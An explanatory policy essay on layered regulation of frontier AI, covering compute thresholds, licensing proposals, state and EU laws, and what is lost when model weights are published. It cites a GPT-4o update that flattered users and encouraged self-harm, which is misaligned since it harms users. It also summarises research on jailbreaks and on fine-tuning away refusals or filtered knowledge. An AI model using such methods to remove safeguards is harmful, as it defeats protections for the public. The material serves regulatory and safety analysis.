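# Regulating frontier AI in layers, and the place of limits on open release

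## What it means to regulate frontier AI in layers

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules that governments apply or propose to apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so laws often use training compute instead, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26.

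Most proposals combine several rules, or layers. One sets which developers and models are covered, another what developers must test, another who can refuse a release, and others what happens afterwards. How well each layer works depends on the others. Suppose a law requires a permit to publish any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^25 can publish without a permit. A developer above the threshold has to apply, but if the law requires no tests, the official who decides has little evidence except the developer's own account of what the model can do.

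A safety framework is a developer's written rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. Pre-release evaluations test a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before it is released. An independent verifier is an outside body, licensed or registered by government, that assesses a developer's safety work. An emergency stop power lets a regulator halt a model's release or use when it judges danger to be imminent. Some rules also cover internal use, which is a developer's own use of a model it has not released.

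### From private models to open source

Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, so types of release differ mainly in how widely the weights are shared.

The most closed kind of model is private, meaning only its developer can use it. With hosted access, people use the model through the developer's servers, as they do with ChatGPT or Claude, but the weights stay private. Open release means publishing the weights for anyone to download, with or without the code and training data, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Full open source goes further. *Regulating Machine Learning Open Source Software* sets three conditions for it: others can access the source code, documentation and data; they have legal permission to use the software; and it comes in a form they can build on. GPT-Neo, from the nonprofit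 group EleutherAI, meets all three. Some developers that offer only hosted access have also called their work "open source", so the label is a poor guide to what a company has released.

For a regulator, the big step on this range is from hosted access to open release. A company that hosts a model can block a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have copies on their own machines, and they can also train the safeguards away. Releasing the code and data as well matters a great deal to researchers, but by then the developer has already lost control. A leak has much the same effect as a deliberate release. An early version of LLaMA leaked in 2023, and Meta could not get it off the internet.

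Other people can also use published weights to make derivative models, for example by training them further. Publishing weights raises the question of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow. A dangerous model may add little risk if anyone can already download a comparable one.

### Two meanings of "licence"

In software, a licence is usually a copyright licence, which is the owner's permission to use, copy or change the work, often on conditions. The "broad usage licence" that came with GPT-Neo is an example. A regulatory licence is a government's permission for a developer to train, use or release a model. A company could publish weights under the most generous copyright licence and still break the law if it lacked a required regulatory licence.

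People in this debate use "licensing regime" to mean a system of regulatory licences. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a regime in which developers register with a government body and follow the practices it requires while they train and deploy their models. Supporters of licensing want rules that apply before harm occurs. Liability law acts only after someone has suffered harm, and they worry that some harms from advanced AI would be too severe to wait for.

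### The building blocks of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (July 2023), is an early and fairly complete statement of the idea of combining such rules. Some of its many co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, companies that the rules would bind. In a summary with the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledge that readers may suspect a bias towards industry and call the suspicion healthy.

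They define frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control, that would severely threaten public safety and global security. This definition is harder to apply than the compute thresholds in today's laws, because nobody can know whether a model meets it without testing.

The case for using several rules at once rests on three difficulties. New capabilities appear unpredictably, sometimes only after release, when users find better prompts or connect the model to other tools. Safeguards inside a model are unreliable because users find ways around them ("jailbreaks"). And a model costs far more to train than to use, so anyone who steals or downloads it can cheaply use what its developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make. No single rule deals with all three. Testing before release will miss capabilities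 that users discover later, and monitoring after release comes too late if the weights have already leaked.

The white paper's answer has three building blocks:

- **Standards** for developing and deploying frontier models, revised as the technology changes.
- **Visibility** for regulators, through disclosure duties, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Compliance**, which could run from voluntary certification to a regulator with powers to punish, and perhaps to licences for deployment and even for development.

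Anderljung and colleagues suggested four minimum standards: risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and reassessment when new information arrives. They left open whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time. They called publishing models below the frontier "an important public good" but favored more restraint with frontier models, without specifying how much.

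Much of this has since become common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds four recurring measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All four come from the first two blocks. Licensing, the strictest option in the third block, is not among them.

### Permission for chips, training and release

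Microsoft endorsed a licensing regime in May 2023, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Support for Licensing*, and OpenAI also argued for one that year. The most developed licensing proposal divided a model's life into stages and required approval at each.

In testimony to Congress in June 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, recommended that companies report large chip clusters, training runs and trained models to the government. The example thresholds included 1,000 AI chips and 10^26 operations. By August, Matheny had gone further in an op-ed described in GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023). Matheny proposed that a federal regulator track and license large concentrations of AI chips, and that a regulator or outside evaluator review each finished model before release.

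The fullest account of the three gates is an unsigned, undated policy document, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*. It links to a paper from April 2023 and describes LLaMA as Meta's most recent powerful model, which stopped being true that July, so it probably dates from the months between. Its scheme works like this:

1. Anyone who gathers a critical mass of specialised chips, for example more than 1,000, needs a licence. The holder must have adequate cybersecurity and must report large training runs.
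2. A training run above a higher threshold needs its own licence, which depends on the methods the developer will use to keep the model from, say, designing bioweapons or escaping as a computer worm. The example threshold is 10^27 "bit operations", a unit that does not compare directly with the plain operations counted in later laws.
3. The finished model goes through an independent evaluation, and a pass yields a licence to release it.

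The reason for regulating chips, training and release together is practical. Anyone can publish a model anonymously by uploading a file, so a rule about release is hard to enforce unless the government already knows who is training what. It cannot know that unless it knows where the chips are. Tracking chips and training is not enough either, because chips are harmless until someone uses them, and a determined developer could train a model in segments that each fall below the thresholds. The check at release is then the last chance to catch that model.

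Developers that publish a model's weights face stricter requirements than those that offer hosted access, because a hosted model's safety can be improved later, while published weights let other people modify the model permanently. The licence applies only to the first publication, after which the document treats the spread of the model as unstoppable. The document admits that this leaves a gap for derivative models. A lone individual could make one with little computing power and upload it anonymously, so a licence requirement for them would be practically unenforceable. The decision to license the first publication is therefore very important, and it has to rely on whatever tests exist at the time.

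In one of the signed versions that followed, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that oversight should cover hardware, training and release, and compared the review of a frontier model to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of a rocket launch. Models found insufficiently safe could be held back until the developer fixed them. Alstott's example threshold for reporting a cluster was 10,000 chips, ten times Matheny's figure of three months earlier, which suggests how provisional these numbers were. One sentence of the testimony, on AI hastening the spread of weapons, appears almost word for word in the unsigned document, which suggests a shared draft but does not identify an author.

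Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how the gates might work. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model there and a third to deploy it. Smith also considers simpler designs, such as a single licence granted before development starts, or a deployment licence with conditions on how the developer trained the model. Smith rejects a regime that looks only at deployment, because a competing country could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before regulators had a release to review.

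Matheny, Alstott and Smith all worked at RAND, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it may seem. But Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) also use the same three parts, under the name "AI Oversight", in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They ask whether the US government could build such a regime from powers it already has, and conclude that those powers could cover parts of it but a complete regime would need new legislation. They rated export controls as likely to see further use. In June 2026 the government used export controls to temporarily block access by non-US citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

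### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote the permit idea into a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. A model bill is a text for legislators to adopt or adapt, and Congress did not enact this one. The commentator Zvi went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*.

The bill would have created a new federal agency and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern:

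| Level | Which systems | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those below 10^24 operations in the final training run | No restrictions |
| Medium | At first, those at or above 10^24 that meet no higher test | Registration of the training plan, then monthly testing |
| High | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Permits |
| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Deployment rules within 30 months |

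Under the bill, a developer whose medium-concern system reached 80% on any of the listed benchmarks would have to stop training, because the system would now count as high-concern. The developer would then need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment, and would have to apply again after a substantial change. Panels of three officials, chosen at random, would score each application within 60 days. The President could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year, suspend permits, seize weights and order a general moratorium.

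The bill had a separate, mild clause on open release. It required the agency to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of removing a dangerous model from the market, and did not let it decide automatically either way. Zvi nevertheless concludes that, under any serious reading of the bill, a high-concern model with published weights would have to be illegal because of how permit applications were scored. Applicants for a deployment permit would have earned credit for plans to trace the model's use, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent risky modifications, and monitor it and shut it down. A developer that publishes weights can't promise any of these things, or that the model will stay well behaved, since others can retrain it.

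That may be too quick, because the bill left the agency to decide how much each item counted. But general requirements about monitoring and shutdown can amount to a ban on open release without mentioning it, and anyone who reads only the clause on open source could easily miss this.

### The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

California nearly enacted a broad regime of its own in the same year. Its S.B. 1047 would have placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and required the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state laws that followed are lighter, and CSIS finds that none of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York include the shutdown requirement. The EU AI Act does not include it either.

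- **The EU AI Act**, enacted in June 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details.
- **California's S.B. 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and centres on published safety frameworks.
- **New York's RAISE Act** passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and its final text covers the same class of developers as California's law.
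- **Illinois S.B. 315**, which the state had approved by June 2026, goes further than either by making third-party evaluation compulsory.

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the federal government access to models before release. The proposed FRONTIER Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and a bill from Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim would go further. China's export controls on AI technology are also at the draft stage.

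## Which safeguards are lost when model weights are published

Many of the rules described so far assume that the developer can change or withdraw a model after release, which it cannot do once the weights are public. A regulator could order the developer to halt the model, but the order would not stop copies that others had downloaded. Open release therefore weakens every rule that applies afterwards, and a regime that allows it has to rely more on rules that apply earlier, to the training data, the tests and the decision to release.

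In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) checked which parts of a general framework for managing AI risks would still work for a model with published weights. For medium-risk models, the general framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where it runs. All three require the developer to stay between the user and the model. Several of the authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, so they have no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

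The loss matters more as open models improve. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), part of the government-backed International AI Safety Report, lists these protections as tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. None of them works on a model that people run on their own machines. The update also puts leading open models less than a year behind leading closed ones. If that gap holds, people will be able to download models about as capable as those three companies' within a year or so, without the protections.

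### From training data to withdrawal

| Safeguard | Hosted access | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The model lacks the knowledge | Survives, but others can put the knowledge back |
| Trained refusals | Work, though some users get round them | Come with the weights, but are easy to remove |
| Input and output filters | Developer runs them on every request | Optional for the user |
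| User identification | Developer can check and ban customers | Lost once copies circulate |
| Usage monitoring | Developer can look for patterns of abuse | Lost |
| Patching | Reaches every user | Reaches those who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | Developer switches the model off | Impossible for existing copies |

**Filtered training data** is the safeguard that publication leaves most intact. A developer can remove text about dangerous pathogens, for example, before training starts, so that the model never learns it. Nobody can recover that knowledge by switching off a safeguard, because the model doesn't have it. Someone who wants it has to supply it, either by training the model further or by including the relevant documents with a question.

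**Trained refusals** are also stored in the weights, so a newly downloaded model still refuses harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away with little data, time or money. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. The team behind Apertus, a fully open multilingual model, assumes that refusals will disappear and strips them out before testing for dangerous capabilities (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

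Hosted models are also vulnerable to some extent, because several companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further) on the company's servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo a hosted model's safety training for less than 20 cents. But a host can inspect the training data, reject the job or close the service. A developer that has published its weights can do none of these, so Gomes goes too far in concluding that restricting open release misses the deeper problem.

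**Input and output filters** are separate programs that check requests and answers. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, and a company building a product may find them useful, but a malicious user won't run them.

With **user identification and usage monitoring**, a host can find out who its customers are, notice when an account sends a suspicious series of requests, and close that account. A developer that publishes weights could ask for a name before each download, but this would identify only the first holder of each copy. After that, the developer cannot see who is using the model or what for. It also cannot reliably mark AI-generated text and images, because a user who runs the model locally can leave the marking out. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

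Developers lose much of their ability to **patch or withdraw** a model once they publish its weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, reached more than 3 million a month. If evaluators found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone use it. Every product built on the old weights would keep the fault until its maker switched.

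Hosted safeguards also fail often. Bengio and colleagues cite developers' figures for major models released up to July 2025, in which attackers given ten tries got specially written inputs past the defences about half the time. Those models are now old. The advantage of hosting is that a host that learns of a successful attack can change the filter for everyone, and the attacker then has to start again.

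### A decision that works in one direction

A developer can publish a private model's weights at any time but cannot make them private again afterward. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone determined can find a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere.

Because published weights can't be recalled, a developer has a reason to wait even when it thinks a model is probably safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer believes there is a 5% chance that six months of hosted use would reveal a danger serious enough to keep the weights private. If it hosts the model first, then in 95 cases out of 100 it publishes a harmless model six months late, and in 5 it avoids releasing a dangerous one. Waiting is worthwhile if the harm from one dangerous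 release is more than 19 times the harm from the delay (95 ÷ 5). The case for waiting is weaker if people can already download a comparable model, because publishing then adds little risk.

Hosted use may not reveal a model's dangers. Fairly simple modifications can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised, and Casper and colleagues say that researchers poorly understand these untapped abilities in open models. Some of what a published model can do will become clear only after people have begun to modify it.

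Staged release is the usual compromise. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI used it for GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then offered wider hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have stopped or reversed any step before the last. This is partly the company's own account, but it shows that a developer committed to open models can delay publishing weights.

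Developers who host a model keep these options only while its weights stay secret. Theft would have the same effect as the LLaMA leak, possibly with a more capable model that its developer never prepared for publication. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

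### Building safeguards into the weights

If the weights are all that a developer can still influence, an obvious response is to build the safeguards into them. Researchers first tried to do this after training, with unlearning, which aims to make a model forget a subject. The results have been poor, and unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than remove it. Inventors of unlearning methods often report that they resist hostile retraining on thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them.

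O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried keeping the knowledge out from the start. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A baseline model saw all the text. For the others, the team first removed documents related to biological threats:

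1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Nearly 92% of the documents in the main training set passed.
2. Under the stricter of two filters, the team discarded all the rest.
3. Under the weaker filter, a small language model took a second look at the flagged documents from the final phase of training and let the harmless ones back in.

The second look used less than 1% of the computing power that training required, so cost is not much of an objection to filtering.

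The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder version in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored close to chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

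The team then attacked its own models by training them on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with the best protections added after training. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly wore down those added protections but made no difference to the filtered models. Filtering therefore looks like a good answer to accidental damage.

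The resistance to deliberate attacks is weaker than the figure of 305 million tokens suggests, because that is only about 0.06% of the text in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one attack run takes close to 10 hours on a single high-end chip, which costs about $50 at $5 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues ask whether this much resistance is enough, and they place more hope in the difficulty of finding suitable text. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

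The difficulty of removing safeguards may protect less than it seems to. Tse and colleagues observe that most users never have to remove a safeguard themselves, because one skilled team can do it and publish the result. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable group willing to share its work, not just the average user.

The study has other limits:

- **Supplied text.** When the team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they used it well. A further protection added after training helped with this, but none of the models withstood retraining and supplied text together. The team adds that someone who can find such a passage could also just read it.
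- **Type of harm.** Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge and fails for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. In computer security, the knowledge needed for attack and defence overlaps so much that it may be impossible to remove only one.
- **Size.** By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), each model took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. That is more than 400 times below the EU's main threshold, so the experiment involved nothing close to a frontier model.

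Three studies from 2026 have taken the idea further, all with even smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, became so weak at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the unfiltered model needed about one 30th. Under hostile retraining, the best version of their method withstood 13 times as much text as a leading unlearning method. Whole-document filtering, the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, withstood only 1.5 times as much as the unlearning method, which suggests that its advantage over unlearning depends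 a good deal on the set-up.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, kept the document filter and added regular training steps that pushed the model away from medical text. In their largest model, which had about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo this, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The twentyfold gain is impressive for such a simple change, but 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of fifteen or twenty novels. The figure for filtering alone is about 3,000 times lower than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so their results don't contradict each other, but the gap shows that a single figure for "resistance" means little on its own.

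The most discouraging result comes from Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom also work at the UK AI Security Institute. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein properties. As intended, the models got worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. Training on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues rely on the missing data being hard to get, but here it was easy to get from a public database.

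Findings conflict on whether any of this improves in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of the original training text needed to restore the lost ability grew with model size, while Rathi and Radford found that it shrank. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found one attempt at filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss, a larger release. Filtering requires few resources and is worth doing, particularly against accidental damage. But a regulator deciding on an open release today should assume that a competent group can restore whatever the developer left out.

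### What publication adds

Publication also lets other people study a model, check it and run it privately, and each of these can make AI safer.

The evidence is strongest for independent safety research. Some of this work, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), is impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model published in January 2025, which allowed outside researchers to do safety work on a model close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models to allow the same kind of research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that open models are easier to study for safety and have greater potential for misuse.

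Bengio and colleagues conclude that publishing a model's weights makes outsiders more likely to find its flaws but doesn't guarantee that they will. Outsiders found the fault in GPT-4o without its weights, and OpenAI could then fix it for everyone. More people can inspect an open model, and in more depth, but fewer users benefit from what they find. Attackers can inspect it too, and may use it to discover weaknesses in similar closed models. A developer can get some of the benefit of outside inspection by giving auditors private access to the weights, though it then chooses its own inspectors.

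Open models help protect privacy because users can run them on their own servers. A hospital that does this doesn't have to send patient records to another company. Bengio and colleagues count this among the benefits of open models but don't estimate how much harm it prevents. The largest models need expensive hardware, so their privacy benefit goes mainly to organisations that can afford it. People with ordinary computers get the benefit from smaller models, which are less likely to fall under frontier rules.

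A related advantage of open weights is that users don't depend on a host. When the US government blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, customers abroad had no way to keep using them. Nobody can cut off a downloaded model in this way. This protects users if a company or government later decides to withdraw access, but it also makes a dangerous release impossible to correct.

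Gomes builds on this to argue that, because few countries have the chips to train advanced models, restricting open weights would leave the others dependent on foreign hosts and push some users towards channels that nobody monitors. The claim about dependence is persuasive, since a study that Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and that 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. The evidence that users would move to unmonitored channels is indirect. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of AI chips, which shows that people evade controls on hardware, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But the employers had banned tools that were publicly available, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do if a developer never published a frontier model's weights.

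## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

A legislature has to decide early which developers its rules on testing and release will cover. It can set thresholds based on training compute, revenue or spending, or what a model can do in tests, or it can regulate the company as a whole. The American laws mostly use compute to determine which models are covered, and revenue or spending to determine which companies have the heaviest duties.

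*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database, contains useful criteria for comparing these options. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must aim for definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply.

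### Training compute

Training compute appeals to lawmakers in large part because a developer can estimate it before the run starts. The usual formula is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. One multiplication and one addition produce the prediction, and about four more operations work out how to correct the parameter. N counts only active parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. A model with a trillion parameters may have only 50 billion active.

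Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is 20% over the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but only about an eighth of the 10^26 in the proposed FRONTIER Act. A model trained on the same data would need about 417 billion active parameters to reach 10^26.

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In mid-2025, industry observers estimated that this later training made up 10 to 20% of the total computation, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). At 20%, a model whose main run used 9 × 10^24 operations would use about 1.1 × 10^25 in total, which is above the EU's threshold.

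The American laws count the compute a developer uses for later training toward the threshold, but other questions are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should also count the compute it uses to generate artificial training data, restart a failed run, or try an experimental technique that doesn't help. If a model keeps learning while people use it, the total might never stop growing. Legislators could answer these questions, but each state might answer differently, and a company close to the threshold would choose whichever method kept it below.

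Training compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. These models also do better when they have more time to think, so some of their ability comes from computing power used after training, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count.

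The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision, along with a way for developers to show that a model above the threshold does not belong in that category. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that as of April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

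### Revenue and spending

A revenue threshold exempts small companies and lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on a handful of large ones. Revenue is also easier to check than compute, at least for companies that publish accounts.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, has two financial tiers in addition to its compute threshold, while the state laws have one. New York's governor signed the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (S.B. 315) that July.

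| Text | Models | Companies with heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Over 10^26 operations | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| California, New York, Illinois | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | No revenue or spending test |

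The EU also has a lower threshold. A model that produces text, speech, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk".

The American figures are hard to compare because a company can be large under California's rules but not the FRONTIER Act, or the reverse. A company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years is large in California but has not spent enough to be large under the FRONTIER Act. A company that earns $40 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion is large under the FRONTIER Act but not in California.

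The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large or very large only if it meets both revenue and spending thresholds, which leaves an odd gap. A laboratory that has spent $12 billion but has no product, and has earned only $45 million in three years, would fall into neither category. It would still owe the basic duties that apply to every developer above 10^26. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted the laboratory even from those duties, because the draft set a $50 million revenue floor for all frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

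The state thresholds have risen through negotiation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns. One raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Another removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, so the Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's original law covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models. An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

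The amendments to New York's law also removed a provision on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. According to *New York's RAISE Act*, published by Mondaq, the original law covered such models if their computing costs exceeded $5 million. Distillation is one of the cheaper ways to get a capable model with little compute.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms, but these are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations. Only Congress could lower the threshold. The thresholds are not yet law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor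 by mid-September.

### Tested capability

A rule based on capability would cover a small model that can help design a pathogen and leave out a huge one that can't. Legislators care about what a model can do, and under the EU's legal definition, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Training compute above a set threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this definition.

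Capability makes a poor trigger, though, because test results may come only after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about how to measure the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive. They also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. The Center for AI Policy's model bill, which used a benchmark trigger, had this weakness.

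A regulator can reduce the problem by using a crude threshold to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what happens next. A company then gains nothing by avoiding the test. This works only if the threshold is low enough to include the models that might fail.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on how much a developer spends rather than on the models it builds. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

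They also argue that some risks don't depend only on the properties of one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together, none of them above a threshold. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends on what else the model can access. A rule based on a single model's properties would cover few of these cases.

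Rules aimed at companies also avoid having to define a new model. Companies constantly fine-tune, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report on each "new" model has to specify how much change makes a model new. A law aimed at the company can instead require it to report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found in any of its models. Proponents compare AI companies to banks. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight through bad management, whereas a pill does not normally become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

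That comparison fits hosted access well and open release badly, because published weights are much more like the pill.

One objection is that a company could avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. The definition of related companies still needs careful wording. The state laws count companies together if they are under common control, "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, through an intermediary. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and adding one word would fix it.

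The more serious objection is that dangerous models can come from developers with little money. California's legislators accepted this in the findings of S.B. 53, where they warned that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Universities and charities may have no revenue in the ordinary sense. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

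A spending threshold will cover developers that train frontier models from scratch, which is so expensive that Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms doing it. But it may miss a small developer that distils a larger model or adapts published weights at a fraction of the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They expect that strict limits on using or possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so they favour investing in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

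Their case for company-wide duties is stronger than their case for dropping compute as a trigger. They also discuss a hybrid, in which a company takes on duties covering all its activities once it has trained a single model using more than 10^26 operations. California's law is already close to this. It uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must have a safety framework, but the framework must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights as well as tests of particular models.

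### The dispute over S.B. 1047

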